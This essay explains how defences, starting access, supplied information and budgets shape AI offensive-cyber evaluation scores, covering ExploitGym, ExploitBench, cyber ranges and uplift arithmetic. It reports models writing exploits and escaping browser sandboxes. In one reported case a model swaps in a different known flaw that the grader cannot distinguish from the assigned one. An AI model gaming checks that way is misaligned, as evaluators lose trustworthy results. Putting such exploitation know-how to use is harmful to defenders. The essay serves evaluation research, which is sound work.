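# How the target's defences and the attacker's starting conditions change what AI cyber evaluations show about real attacks

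## What a cyber test score measures, and what uplift means

AI cyber evaluations test a model's offensive cyber capability, meaning what it can do towards breaking into computer systems. Developers run them before they release a model, and government institutes and academic groups run their own. In a typical test, the model works as an agent, using tools such as a command line over many steps. Software called a scaffold supplies the tools, manages the model's memory and calls the model again after each step. The result is usually the number of tasks solved, such as 10 out of 40.

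Companies and governments use these counts to judge how much a model would help a real attacker. This is hard to infer because a count holds only for the target and starting conditions that the testers chose. Real targets have a defender environment, meaning everything on the target's side that affects an attack, including software protections, access controls, monitoring and people who respond. Many tests leave most of it out.

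### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or configuration that an attacker might use. The *vulnerability* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary lists more than a dozen definitions, many of which are broader and also cover weaknesses in procedures and internal controls.

An exploit is an input or program that turns a vulnerability into a real security breach. Building one can take a lot of work even after the vulnerability is found. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, call a vulnerability "not yet an attack". An input that crashes a program proves that a flaw exists, but an attacker needs to make the program do something more useful, such as open a forbidden file or run the attacker's code. Privilege is what an account or program is allowed to do on a system, and much of attacking involves gaining more privilege than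 the system's owner intended.

A mitigation is a built-in protection that makes a vulnerability harder to exploit without removing it. One common mitigation, address space layout randomisation, places a program's code and data at unpredictable positions in memory, so an attacker who can corrupt memory does not know where that code and data are.

A zero-day is a vulnerability with no patch yet, and an N-day is one whose patch the vendor has published. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google's threat intelligence group, uses a stricter definition of zero-day that covers only flaws attackers used before a patch was public. It counted 90 of these in 2025. It also reports that mitigations forced some attackers to chain three or more vulnerabilities to get into well-protected parts of mobile phones. N-days remain dangerous on machines whose owners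 haven't installed the patch, and benchmarks rely on them because a tester has to know that the flaw is there.

### Three kinds of test

In a capture-the-flag task (CTF), the agent connects to a deliberately vulnerable server and looks for a hidden string, the flag. Grading requires only a string comparison, which is a large part of the format's appeal. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk on testing at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the format's weaknesses. The tasks mostly run on Linux servers. The network has at most a handful of machines, which can all reach one another, and few false trails. Tasks with good defensive monitoring are very hard to find. CTFs are also becoming too easy. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, tested Anthropic's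 Claude Code agent on a set of challenges. Almost every human participant using a 2025 chatbot had failed the harder ones. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

Exploitation benchmarks start from a known vulnerability and require a working exploit. ExploitGym has 898 such tasks, drawn from ordinary programs, the JavaScript engine inside Chromium-based browsers and the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. To succeed, it must retrieve a flag that only code with illegitimate privileges can reach. A second AI agent then reads the record to check that the first used the intended flaw rather than an easier one. Testers can switch individual mitigations on and off, which makes the benchmark unusually informative about software defences. It does not test whether the agent can find the flaw, get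 into a network or stay unnoticed there.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent must chain many steps to reach a goal. Cyber ranges are older than AI testing. NIST's *Cyber Ranges* describes them as interactive simulations of an organisation's network, systems and tools, built for training people and testing products. "The Last Ones", one of the ranges in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) combines the break-in through a web application with the work that follows inside the network. It argues that tests of isolated skills do not fully capture the point at which finding flaws and writing exploits begin to produce a real compromise.

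A range is closer to a real attack in length and layout than a CTF is, but it may still be poorly defended. In AISI's ranges, the agent starts with initial access, meaning a first foothold inside the target's network. AISI noted in 2026 that the ranges lacked active defenders, meaning people or systems that investigate alerts and respond during an attack. The ranges also lacked defensive tooling, such as endpoint protection, the software on each machine that detects and blocks suspicious activity, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts.

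### Capability, uplift and risk

When AISI reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, it is reporting a capability: what one model did in one test. The figure does not tell anyone how often a particular criminal group, given the same foothold, would have finished the job without the model. That second question is about uplift, the difference AI makes to what a given attacker achieves against a given target:

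uplift = P(success with AI) − P(success without AI)

Both probabilities must refer to the same attacker, target and budget of time and money. If any of these differs, subtracting one probability from the other no longer isolates the effect of the AI.

The field uses "uplift" more loosely than this. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that AISI has tied uplift studies to harmful tasks by bad actors, RAND researchers have counted any gain in human performance, and OpenAI has used the word for improvement from one model version to the next. The paper recommends the neutral term "treatment effect" because access to AI can also leave people's performance unchanged or worsen it, and the subtraction above can give a negative result. Its most important point for reading cyber scores is that a benchmark does not compare people with and without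 the model, so a high score does not imply that users will do better at real tasks.

Measuring uplift requires a comparison group. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes threat simulations in which people attempt a sequence of attack steps with and without a model, and testers measure how much access to the model raises the success rate. The result depends on what "without" means. The Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* compares what users achieve with a model to what they would achieve without any frontier model. A developer deciding whether to release one more model may care about a narrower comparison, with attackers who already have the models now on the market, and that comparison will usually show less uplift.

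Some invented figures show how much the target matters. Suppose that one model, with one fixed budget, helps in the cases below.

| Attacker and target (all figures invented) | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, undefended network | 10% | 70% | 60 points |
| Same novice, defended network | 1% | 3% | 2 points |
| Expert, undefended network | 90% | 95% | 5 points |

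The model is the same in every row. A test on the undefended network would give it a high score, and for the novice that score would reflect a large real effect. Against the defended network, the same novice gains almost nothing. The expert also gains little, but because they hardly needed help.

Risk is a separate quantity, because it depends on how many attackers there are, how often they try, which targets they choose and how much damage each success does. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models risk as an expected yearly loss, calculated by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. The paper calls capability assessments "an imperfect proxy" for risk, and divides uplift into gains in efficacy, in volume and in the targets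 within reach.

A smaller uplift can add more to expected losses than a larger one, once each is multiplied by the number of attempts and the loss per successful attack. To continue the invented example, suppose novices make 1,000 attempts a year on each kind of network, and a successful attack costs $50,000 on an undefended network and $5 million on a defended one, whose owner had more to protect. The 60-point uplift then adds $30 million a year in expected losses (1,000 × 0.60 × $50,000), and the 2-point uplift adds $100 million (1,000 × 0.02 × $5 million). So a small uplift against defended targets doesn't prove that the risk is small. That uplift also has to be measured quite precisely, since a one-point error changes the estimate by $50 million a year. The example also holds the number of attempts constant, which AI may well change.

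### Why scores mislead in both directions

The easier the test environment, the more a score overstates success against real targets. An environment can be easier because it lacks defences or because it gives the model information a real attacker might not have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, warns that results from tests in which models analyse source code do not reliably transfer to settings where the attacker cannot see the code. The choice of test can also change the result greatly. One AI system placed in the top 3% of picoCTF, a high-school-level competition, but solved nothing in the professional-level PlaidCTF. A model can also score higher without being better at hacking if its training data included the test's answers.

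A tight token budget, by contrast, can make a score understate what a model can do. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per task in its suite of shorter cyber tasks, and it acknowledges that this limit and its simple scaffold understate models' abilities. It keeps the limit so that results stay comparable, because without it recent models succeed so often that AISI can no longer compute its measure of progress. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks under the limit, and it solved the sixth on every attempt when AISI lifted the limit. On its ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that more would improve results further.

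Most automated tests also leave out the human operator. An agent that loses track of its position or repeats a failing command will fail a test, whereas in a real operation a person could correct it in a minute. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, people and AI working together remained the dominant arrangement in cyber operations at the start of 2026. The report cites an attacker who automated 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion and stepped in only for critical decisions. Ghanem said AISI partly addresses this gap by having an expert give the agent hints between its actions. This gives a qualitative sense of how close the agent is to succeeding, but no success rate.

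The lack of defenders makes a test too easy, while a small token budget makes it too hard. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out, and it is impossible to tell from the score alone which is larger.

### The conditions that every test fixes

Every test settles five matters before the agent takes its first step, whether or not the published account mentions them.

| Condition | What the testers decide | A published example |
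|---|---|---|
| Protections | Which mitigations and access controls are on | Wang and colleagues can switch each software mitigation on or off |
| Starting access | Where the agent begins and with what privileges | AISI's ranges start after initial access |
| Information | What the agent knows about the target and its flaws | Wang and colleagues supply an input that triggers the flaw but, by default, withhold the patch |
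| Monitoring | Whether anything detects the agent, and what follows | AISI's ranges carry no penalty for alerts |
| Attacker's resources | Time, tokens, attempts, tools, human help, and a model with or without its safeguards | AISI allows 2.5 million tokens on short tasks and up to 100 million on ranges |

The safeguards in the last row are the training that teaches a deployed model to refuse harmful requests and the filters that block them. Testers often switch safeguards off to find the limit of a model's ability, as Wang and colleagues did for their main experiments, but an ordinary customer cannot do this.

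Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) states several of these conditions for the company's own model, a fairly small one for writing and reasoning about code. Before releasing the model's weights publicly, Meta tested it on 40 CTFs from the public Cybench collection, 10 vulnerable machines from the training platform Hack The Box and 12 exploitation tasks of its own. The agent had two basic tools and ten 15-minute attempts at each task. On the Hack The Box machines, Meta also described the kinds of vulnerability present, and whenever the agent failed an intermediate step, Meta gave it the answer and moved it on to the next.

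Meta then conceded that these tests "under-sample enterprise-relevant behaviors". They did not measure performance in a full corporate environment, with a realistic network layout, identity systems and security controls. Meta said that endpoint detection, barriers to movement between machines, change-management processes and defenders' responses materially affect whether an attack is feasible and whether anyone notices it. It also listed ways the tests could have understated what an attacker could do with the model. The basic tools may have hidden some capability, and Meta did not retrain the model to remove its refusals or strengthen its harmful skills, as a capable attacker could do with public weights.

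The scoring rule also depends on an assumption about defences. Meta counted a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded, reasoning that real attackers have many opportunities. That is fair where a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker. An agent with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, but on a monitored network the first failure might alert someone and prevent further attempts.

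Code World Model solved 10 of the 40 Cybench tasks, against 7 to 11 for three other open-weight models, and none of the four fully compromised a single Hack The Box machine. Meta concluded that release was unlikely to add meaningfully to the risk from models already available. The lack of defences in the tests does not weaken this conclusion much, because all four models faced the same targets, and a model that cannot take over an unmonitored practice machine, even with hints, is unlikely to defeat the well-protected corporate network described in Meta's risk threshold. The conclusion is less well supported on elicitation, the effort to draw out everything a model can do. Meta found that longer attempts added almost nothing, but it had no comparable check on better tools or hostile retraining.

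## Protections built into the target software

Of the five conditions, software mitigations are the easiest to study, because a tester can switch them on or off without changing the rest of the task. Four kinds matter for the tests below. Address space layout randomisation has a version for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that loads the kernel at a new location in memory each time the machine starts. A stack canary is a secret value next to the record of where a function should return. If something overwrites that record, the canary usually changes too, and the program stops. The heap sandbox in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome and other Chromium-based browsers, isolates the memory that holds a web page's objects so that a flaw in the engine does not expose the rest of the process. Limits on unprivileged kernel access reduce the number of kernel features an ordinary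 program can reach, and therefore the number of flaws it could try to use.

### ExploitGym with mitigations off and on

Wang and colleagues drew 520 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks from ordinary programs, such as the video tool FFmpeg, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel. All use real vulnerabilities that already have patches. Address randomisation can be switched on or off for all three kinds of target. Each kind also has a second switch, which controls stack canaries for ordinary programs, the heap sandbox for V8, and, for the kernel, whether ordinary programs can reach a set of extra kernel features.

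In the kernel tasks, the agent starts in a restricted process inside a virtual machine, and only code with kernel privileges can open the disk that holds the flag. The counts below leave out flags that an agent reached through a flaw other than the assigned one.

The mitigations were off in the main runs. Seven models each had one attempt of up to two hours at every task, using a command-line coding tool such as Claude Code or Codex. Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 each solved between 4 and 15. Wang and colleagues then reran each model on the tasks it had solved, with the standard mitigations on.

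| Model | Ordinary programs, off → on | V8, off → on | Linux kernel, off → on | Total, off → on | Share still solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 | 6% |
| Other four models together | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 | 0% |

With mitigations on, every model lost most of its successes, but the weaker models lost a larger share. Mythos Preview solved about three times as many tasks as GPT-5.4 with mitigations off (157 against 54) and 15 times as many with them on (45 against 3). A test on unprotected software therefore understates the gap between these models on protected software.

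One plausible reason is that mitigations add steps to an exploit, and the chances of completing each step multiply. As an invented example, suppose a target's protections add three independent steps. A model that completes each step 80% of the time completes all three 51% of the time, while a model that completes each step 50% of the time completes all three 12.5% of the time. The stronger model is 1.6 times as likely to complete a single step, but about 4 times as likely to complete all three.

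Uplift is a difference, though, so the 15-to-1 ratio does not measure it. An attacker who switched from GPT-5.4 to Mythos Preview would succeed at 103 more of these tasks with mitigations off and 42 more with them on, so by this measure the protections reduced the better model's advantage. The difference is what a defender needs to estimate how many more of their systems are now at risk, while the ratio is more useful to a tester who wants to know whether a new model can do something its predecessors could not.

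The models' ranking also depends on the target. GPT-5.5 solved more kernel tasks than Mythos Preview in both settings, 22 against 12 in the first and 8 against 3 in the second. Mythos Preview solved more V8 tasks in both settings, and its lead grew from 11 tasks (38 against 27) to 14 (17 against 3).

### How much of the fall comes from the mitigations

The reported re-runs do not separate the effect of the mitigations from luck. A task was re-run only if the first attempt had succeeded, and some first attempts succeed by luck. An agent that solves a certain kind of task half the time will fail about half of those it has just solved if it tries them again, even if nothing about the target has changed. To measure the effect of luck, the testers would have had to repeat the solved tasks with the mitigations still off. The ExploitGym paper reports no such control in its main text or appendix,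 and each solved task got only one new attempt.

In a complete second run under the original conditions, the model would fail some tasks it had solved and solve some it had failed, and its total would probably be close to the first. Re-running only the solved tasks counts only the new failures. Mythos Preview failed 741 tasks the first time, and nobody checked whether it could solve any of those with mitigations on.

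*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much luck matters, because it ran each model three times on every bug. When Mythos Preview fully exploited a bug at least once, it typically did so in two of the three runs. If the same rate held in ExploitGym, a control rerun without mitigations would have reproduced about 105 of Mythos Preview's 157 successes. The mitigations would then explain only the fall from 105 to 45, and Mythos Preview would have kept 43% of its successes instead of 29%. At that rate, it would solve about 67 tasks on the full benchmark with mitigations on. These are guesses, since the two benchmarks use different tasks and the ExploitBench runs had mitigations on throughout, but luck could account for a large part of the drop.

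That is unlikely to explain the whole drop in successes. If it did, a control would have reproduced only 29% of Mythos Preview's successes, 6% of GPT-5.4's and none of the 38 from the four weakest models. Wang and colleagues also describe how GPT-5.4 turned a V8 flaw that caused a crash only in a debugging build into full code execution, meaning that it could run code of its own choosing. When they switched the protections back on, GPT-5.4 no longer succeeded, and they could match the failed steps to the protections that blocked them.

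The 15-to-1 ratio is much less certain than the fall, because it depends on GPT-5.4's three remaining successes. Three more successes would have cut the ratio to 7.5 to 1.

Each protection can be switched on independently, but the published re-runs turned on the standard set together, so they don't show which protection stopped which exploit. Some of the failures may also involve flaws that nobody could exploit with the protections on. ExploitGym has no reference exploit for many of its tasks, so a failure might mean that the model lacked the skill or that the task had no solution. This matters for forecasting because a better model can overcome only the first kind of failure.

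### ExploitBench and the stages of an exploit

Lee and Brumley avoid the re-run problem by keeping every deployed protection on throughout, including the heap sandbox, address randomisation and stack canaries. They gave nine models the same 41 V8 bugs in ordinary release builds. Each bug qualified for a $10,000 reward from Google for the first working exploit, which gives some idea of the difficulty. The agent starts with the source code, a short description of the bug and the patch that fixes it, but no input that triggers it. It has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one tool call. Lee and Brumley limited turns rather than time because some models took about eight times as many turns as others in ExploitGym's two hours.

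They also replaced pass or fail with 16 graded stages in five tiers, and automatic checks decide whether the agent has reached each one. To show that an exploit can read protected memory, for example, the agent has to return a random number that the grader has just placed there. The grader repeats its checks three times with the memory rearranged, and a stage counts only if the exploit passes every time. An exploit that works only occasionally gets no credit, which may understate what an attacker with many attempts could do.

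For five of the models, the table shows the number of bugs, out of 41, on which each model reached each level in at least one of three runs. It splits the top tier in two.

| What the agent has shown | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its input runs the code that the patch changed | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 | 41 |
| Its input triggers the flaw, for instance by causing a crash | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 | 16 |
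| It controls some memory inside the heap sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| It reads, writes or locates memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It redirects the program's execution | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It runs code of its choosing (full code execution) | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, reached full code execution on 18 bugs. None of the eight public models did so in these runs, though GPT-5.5 did on one bug when it used OpenAI's own command-line tool instead of the benchmark's standard scaffold. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) is an account of the same tests by Anthropic staff. It gives Mythos Preview's total as 21 of 41 bugs, including extra runs in which the scaffold coached the model.

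Scoring by stage shows large differences among the eight public models, all of which would have scored zero on a pass-or-fail test in the main runs. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 triggered only 5 bugs. Kimi K2.6 triggered 16 but never gained control of anything. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each gained some control inside the sandbox on 10 to 16 bugs, but almost always stopped there.

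That last group is the most informative about defences. These models could do much of an exploit developer's work, but they stopped at the boundary the heap sandbox is designed to enforce. If a human expert could supply the missing part, the model's contribution might still be valuable, but a pass-or-fail score would record none of it. Wang and colleagues also warn that skilled attackers could turn an agent's partial progress into a working exploit. The stages do not measure this uplift, because no human took part, but they show where it might come from.

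Lee and Brumley conclude that the public models lacked the necessary reasoning and did not simply run out of turns, because the models stopped with widely varying amounts of their budget left. Mythos Preview usually finished between turns 110 and 200 on the bugs it fully exploited. Lee and Brumley also say that none of the stages was a limit for Mythos Preview. This claim is too strong, because they base it on the 21 bugs where the model had already escaped the sandbox. It had gained control inside the sandbox on 35 bugs, so on the other 14 the sandbox, or something else about the bug, stopped it too.

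The type of bug also affected the results. The public models got furthest on flaws in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact code format for web pages. None of them gained control even inside the sandbox when the flaw was in the compiler that turns JavaScript into machine code while a page runs. Mythos Preview succeeded on both types. The public models would therefore have scored differently on a benchmark with the same mitigations but a different mix of bugs.

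ExploitBench supports ExploitGym's claim that mitigations widen the gap between models. Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 38 to 27 on ExploitGym's V8 tasks with mitigations off, and by 18 to 0 on ExploitBench with mitigations on. Lucky first attempts cannot explain the ExploitBench result, because both models tried every bug from the start against the full set of protections. The two benchmarks use different bugs and rules, so the sizes of the gaps are not directly comparable, but both benchmarks point to a wider gap with mitigations on. The research organisation Epoch AI made a related point about older cyber benchmarks, on which both models scored close to the maximum. Those scores hid how much better Mythos Preview was at writing exploits, which the two new benchmarks revealed.

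### Stronger protections on a smaller target

An earlier experiment, reported in January in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026), seems at first to contradict this. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 wrote more than 40 working exploits for a zero-day in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. The six scenarios differed in the protections, the restrictions on the exploit and the goal. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six and Opus 4.5 in four. The agents began with a report of the bug and an input that triggered it, according to *Anamnesis*, the code release for the experiment.

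In the hardest scenario, the agent had to write specified text to a file. Heelan had turned on address randomisation, a rule against executing data as code, two defences against redirecting the program's execution, and a sandbox that stopped the program from starting a command shell. The interpreter also lacked all its normal functions for using files and the operating system. GPT-5.2 solved the task in just over three hours, using 50 million tokens at a cost of about $50. Heelan was running four agents at once, so the total cost was closer to $150.

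GPT-5.2 is older than GPT-5.4, which lost 51 of its 54 successes when Wang and colleagues turned on a shorter list of mitigations. The most likely explanation is that the agents in the QuickJS experiment had easier conditions. QuickJS has at most about a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and is at least ten times simpler. The experiment used a single flaw, which both agents turned into broad control over the program's memory, whereas ExploitGym has hundreds of flaws, many of which may give an attacker very little. Each agent also had ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, compared with one new attempt per task in ExploitGym.

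How much a mitigation reduces an attacker's success depends on how much control the flaw gives, how complicated the program is and how many attempts the attacker can make, so a tester cannot measure the effect once and apply the result everywhere. As Heelan's scenarios got harder, the agents could keep finding solutions by using more tokens, up to the limit of Heelan's budget. Exploit developers can keep trying in this way because they can practise on their own copy of the software, where a failed attempt costs money but does not alert anyone.

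Heelan says the exploits relied on known gaps in how protections work in practice, as human exploit developers also do, and did not break any protection in a new and general way. An April 2026 blog post, *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, goes further and argues that agents make "tedious mitigations useless" because they can keep improving an exploit on their own. The ExploitGym results from the following month do not support this for the models of the time. Even if luck explains part of the drop, the mitigations stopped more than half of what the best model could otherwise do, and nearly everything the weaker ones could. The argument is more convincing as a prediction about protections that mainly slow attackers down.

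### Scores since May 2026

ExploitBench was in use for about four months before a model reached a perfect score. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 100% for Astra, 78.5% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI ran Astra without its production safeguards.

As Epoch AI explains, the public leaderboard's main figure is the average fraction of the 16 stages that a model reaches, not the share of bugs it fully exploits. A model that gained complete control inside the sandbox on every bug but never escaped it would reach 9 of the 16 stages each time and score 56%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar calculation, which gives a bug full marks if any of five attempts reaches full code execution. Under that rule, a score of 78.5% could mean full code execution on as many as 32 of the 41 bugs or, in principle,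 on none. A score of 100% can only mean full code execution on all 41.

The larger doubt about Astra's score is contamination, because the bugs are old enough for the model to have learned about them, or about exploits for them, in training. OpenAI says this may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different known flaw and used it to reach full code execution. Lee and Brumley presented their automatic checks as an advantage over ExploitGym's AI judge, and the checks are more consistent. But the check at the top stage confirms what an exploit achieves, not which flaw it used, so a model can get full marks by exploiting a known flaw other than the assigned one.

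OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, says that the company built a new test because of these concerns. The test uses 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends, and it also requires exploits to work in official Chrome releases. Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. The 300-turn limit had seemed generous for the public models of May, but OpenAI says in a footnote to the launch announcement that it kept Sol's score low, and that Sol reached 11.5% with fewer limits.

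Differences in the bugs and the scoring may explain part of Astra's drop from 100% to 39%, so the drop does not measure how much memory had inflated its score. The new bugs may be harder, and OpenAI warns that some may not allow full code execution. The newer figure is presumably an average over repeated attempts, since 39% of 20 bugs is not a whole number, while the older one counts a bug as solved if any of five attempts worked. The comparison between the two models on the new set is more useful. Even against Sol's higher figure, Astra succeeded more than three times as often, on protected software and on flaws it could not have read about in training.

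ExploitGym scores have risen too, but the benchmark is further from its maximum.

| Model | ExploitGym score reported by OpenAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% |

The two Fable figures come from Mythos, the version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Mythos Preview's 157 successes in May were 17.5% of the original 898 tasks. The rules have changed since then. OpenAI used a revised set of 869 tasks and kept the agents offline. It also removed the time limit for its own two models, which it says had little effect. OpenAI gives one score per model and does not state which mitigations were on, although Lee and Brumley note that the benchmark leaves them off by default. The new scores therefore do not show whether models now keep more than 29% of their successes when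 the protections are turned back on.

### From an engine to a whole browser

Both benchmarks run V8 in a standalone program, without the rest of the browser. In Chrome, V8 runs inside a process whose outer sandbox gives it little access to the rest of the computer. Cheng and colleagues compare full code execution in V8 to taking over a single browser tab. That is serious for whatever the user has open in the tab, but an attacker who wants the whole machine still has to escape the outer sandbox, which normally takes at least one more vulnerability. Even a perfect score on ExploitBench does not show that a model can escape that sandbox.

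Lee and Brumley also leave out two things a real attacker would have to do. One is to make the exploit useful after it runs, for instance by avoiding endpoint protection and keeping access to the machine. The other is to make it reliable on a computer whose exact software version and memory layout the attacker does not know. They warn against reading their scores as a success rate for real attacks.

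OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a complete browser. According to the system card, the model had the source code, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents, and its human supervisors could not give it ideas or direct its research. After 29 hours, it had found several previously unknown vulnerabilities and combined them into an exploit that ran code outside the browser's sandbox. OpenAI's experts then discovered that the test build lacked some of the protections in the production version. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official release, and it succeeded after 12 more hours.

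In this accidental test of mitigations, the protections that had been missing delayed the model but did not stop it, much as Heelan's results on QuickJS would suggest. The test covers only one browser and one exploit, and OpenAI has not said which protections were missing. The same system card reports a less alarming result from Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, including attacks on browsers and phones. However, it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The card does not list the protections on either OpenAI's or Irregular's targets, so it is hard to tell how much the two results disagree.

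## What the agent is told and can look up

GPT-6 Astra had the browser's source code when it wrote its exploit. Anyone who attacks open-source software has the same advantage, but someone attacking a company's own payroll system may see only a login page. Two tests with the same flaw and protections can produce very different scores if the testers give the agent different information.

### What testers can supply

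| What the agent gets | Work this saves | Real attacker in a similar position |
|---|---|---|
| Only a live target | None | An outsider attacking closed or custom-built software |
| Source code | Inferring how the program works from its behaviour | Anyone attacking open-source software, or someone who has stolen the code |
| A description of the flaw | Searching for a flaw | Someone who has read a public security advisory |
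| An input that triggers the flaw | Working out how to reach it | Someone whose own testing has just crashed the program, or who has obtained a private bug report |
| The patch | Locating the exact mistake in the code | Someone attacking machines whose owners have not yet updated |
| Hints or answers for single steps | Whatever the hint covers | A novice with an expert's help |
| Internet access | Rediscovering what others have published | Almost any attacker |

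How much each item helps depends on what else the agent has, so the rows do not form a single scale from hard to easy. For example, a description of the flaw adds little if the agent already has the patch. Real attackers also tend to get several items at once. When an open-source project publishes a patch, an attacker can immediately read the changed code, often with an explanation of the flaw. But a vendor of closed software usually releases only a new compiled program, and the attacker has to work out what changed.

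Any test that describes the flaw also skips the search for it, so it covers only the second half of a zero-day attack.

### The patch or a triggering input

Wang and colleagues' ExploitGym lets testers include or withhold each piece of information about a flaw. By default, the agent gets an input that triggers the flaw but not the patch, "to simulate realistic exploitation conditions". This is realistic for an attacker whose fuzzer, a program that feeds software large numbers of generated inputs, has just found a crash. It closely matches how ExploitGym's flaws in ordinary programs were found, since they come mainly from a Google fuzzing service. It is less realistic for an attacker who learns about a flaw from an open-source project's patch, because that attacker can read the patch but may have no input that triggers the flaw.

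Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench gives agents the patch and compiled copies of the vulnerable and repaired programs, but no input that triggers the vulnerability. This puts the agent in the position of an attacker who reads a new patch and tries to attack users before they update.

The two designs are more similar than they seem, because many patches include a test that exercises the flaw, and Lee and Brumley left those tests in. Wang and colleagues took the triggering inputs for their fuzzer-found V8 flaws from the same kind of test. Some ExploitBench agents therefore also had a good starting point, but even with the patch, every public model failed to trigger at least a third of the bugs. ExploitGym's agents are given a triggering input on every task, which probably helps weaker models most, since Mythos Preview could trigger nearly all the ExploitBench bugs without a separate input.

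Supplied inputs also vary in how much they reveal about the flaw. For the V8 flaw that GPT-5.4 turned into full code execution, the five-line input caused only a harmless error on the release build, and the agent had to work out that the flaw could expose memory.

ExploitBench gives its agents help that no real attacker has. The prompt includes documentation for the grading functions, which names the intermediate abilities the agent must demonstrate. The agent can check with the grader, as often as it likes, which of these it has demonstrated. This help would be more useful to a novice than to an experienced exploit developer, who already knows the usual stages and can test an exploit on their own copy of the program.

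Instructions can also differ between models. Wang and colleagues gave every model the same short prompt, but Mythos Preview also had a file of instructions. They acknowledge that a single set of instructions may favour one model and that tailored ones might raise scores. Some of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 may therefore come from its extra instructions.

ExploitGym's switches could be used to measure how much each piece of information helps an agent, but the published runs never vary the information alone. Comparing different benchmarks is a poor substitute. Lee and Brumley describe CyberGym, in which agents get a description and the source code for each of 1,507 vulnerabilities and must produce an input that triggers it. The best result they cite is 20%. They also cite Patch-to-PoC, a study of Linux kernel flaws in which models triggered crashes for 56% of the bugs. The two studies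 used different software and judged success differently, so the higher figure doesn't show that having the patch helped.

These results are also early, and their percentages no longer show what current agents can do. CVE-Bench, a 2025 benchmark that tests agents on exploiting flaws in web applications, reported that they could complete at most 13% of its tasks. By May 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that frontier models performed strongly on many existing cyber benchmarks, including tests of reproducing known vulnerabilities.

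### Source code and a running copy

XBOW, a company that builds autonomous tools for offensive security testing, varied access to source code when it assessed Mythos Preview before release at Anthropic's invitation. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026), XBOW's own account, reports that the model was substantially better than its predecessors at finding candidate vulnerabilities, "especially when source code is available". A candidate is only a suspected flaw, so this result concerns the search for flaws and not the writing of exploits.

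The news report *Claude Mythos AI Tops Rivals On Code Audits* describes a test on fixed versions of open-source applications with known vulnerabilities. In that test, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6 did, and 55% fewer once it had the source code.

Both percentages compare one model with another, so how much the source code itself helped depends on the baseline for the 55%. Suppose Opus 4.6 missed 100 flaws without the code. Mythos Preview would then have missed 58. If the 55% uses that same baseline, Mythos Preview missed 45 with the code, so the code helped it find 13 more flaws. If Opus 4.6 had the code too, the 55% instead means that Mythos Preview, the newer model, makes better use of it. The first reading would help someone estimate how much safer closed-source software is. The second would suggest that tests without source code understate the gap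 between models for attacks on open-source software.

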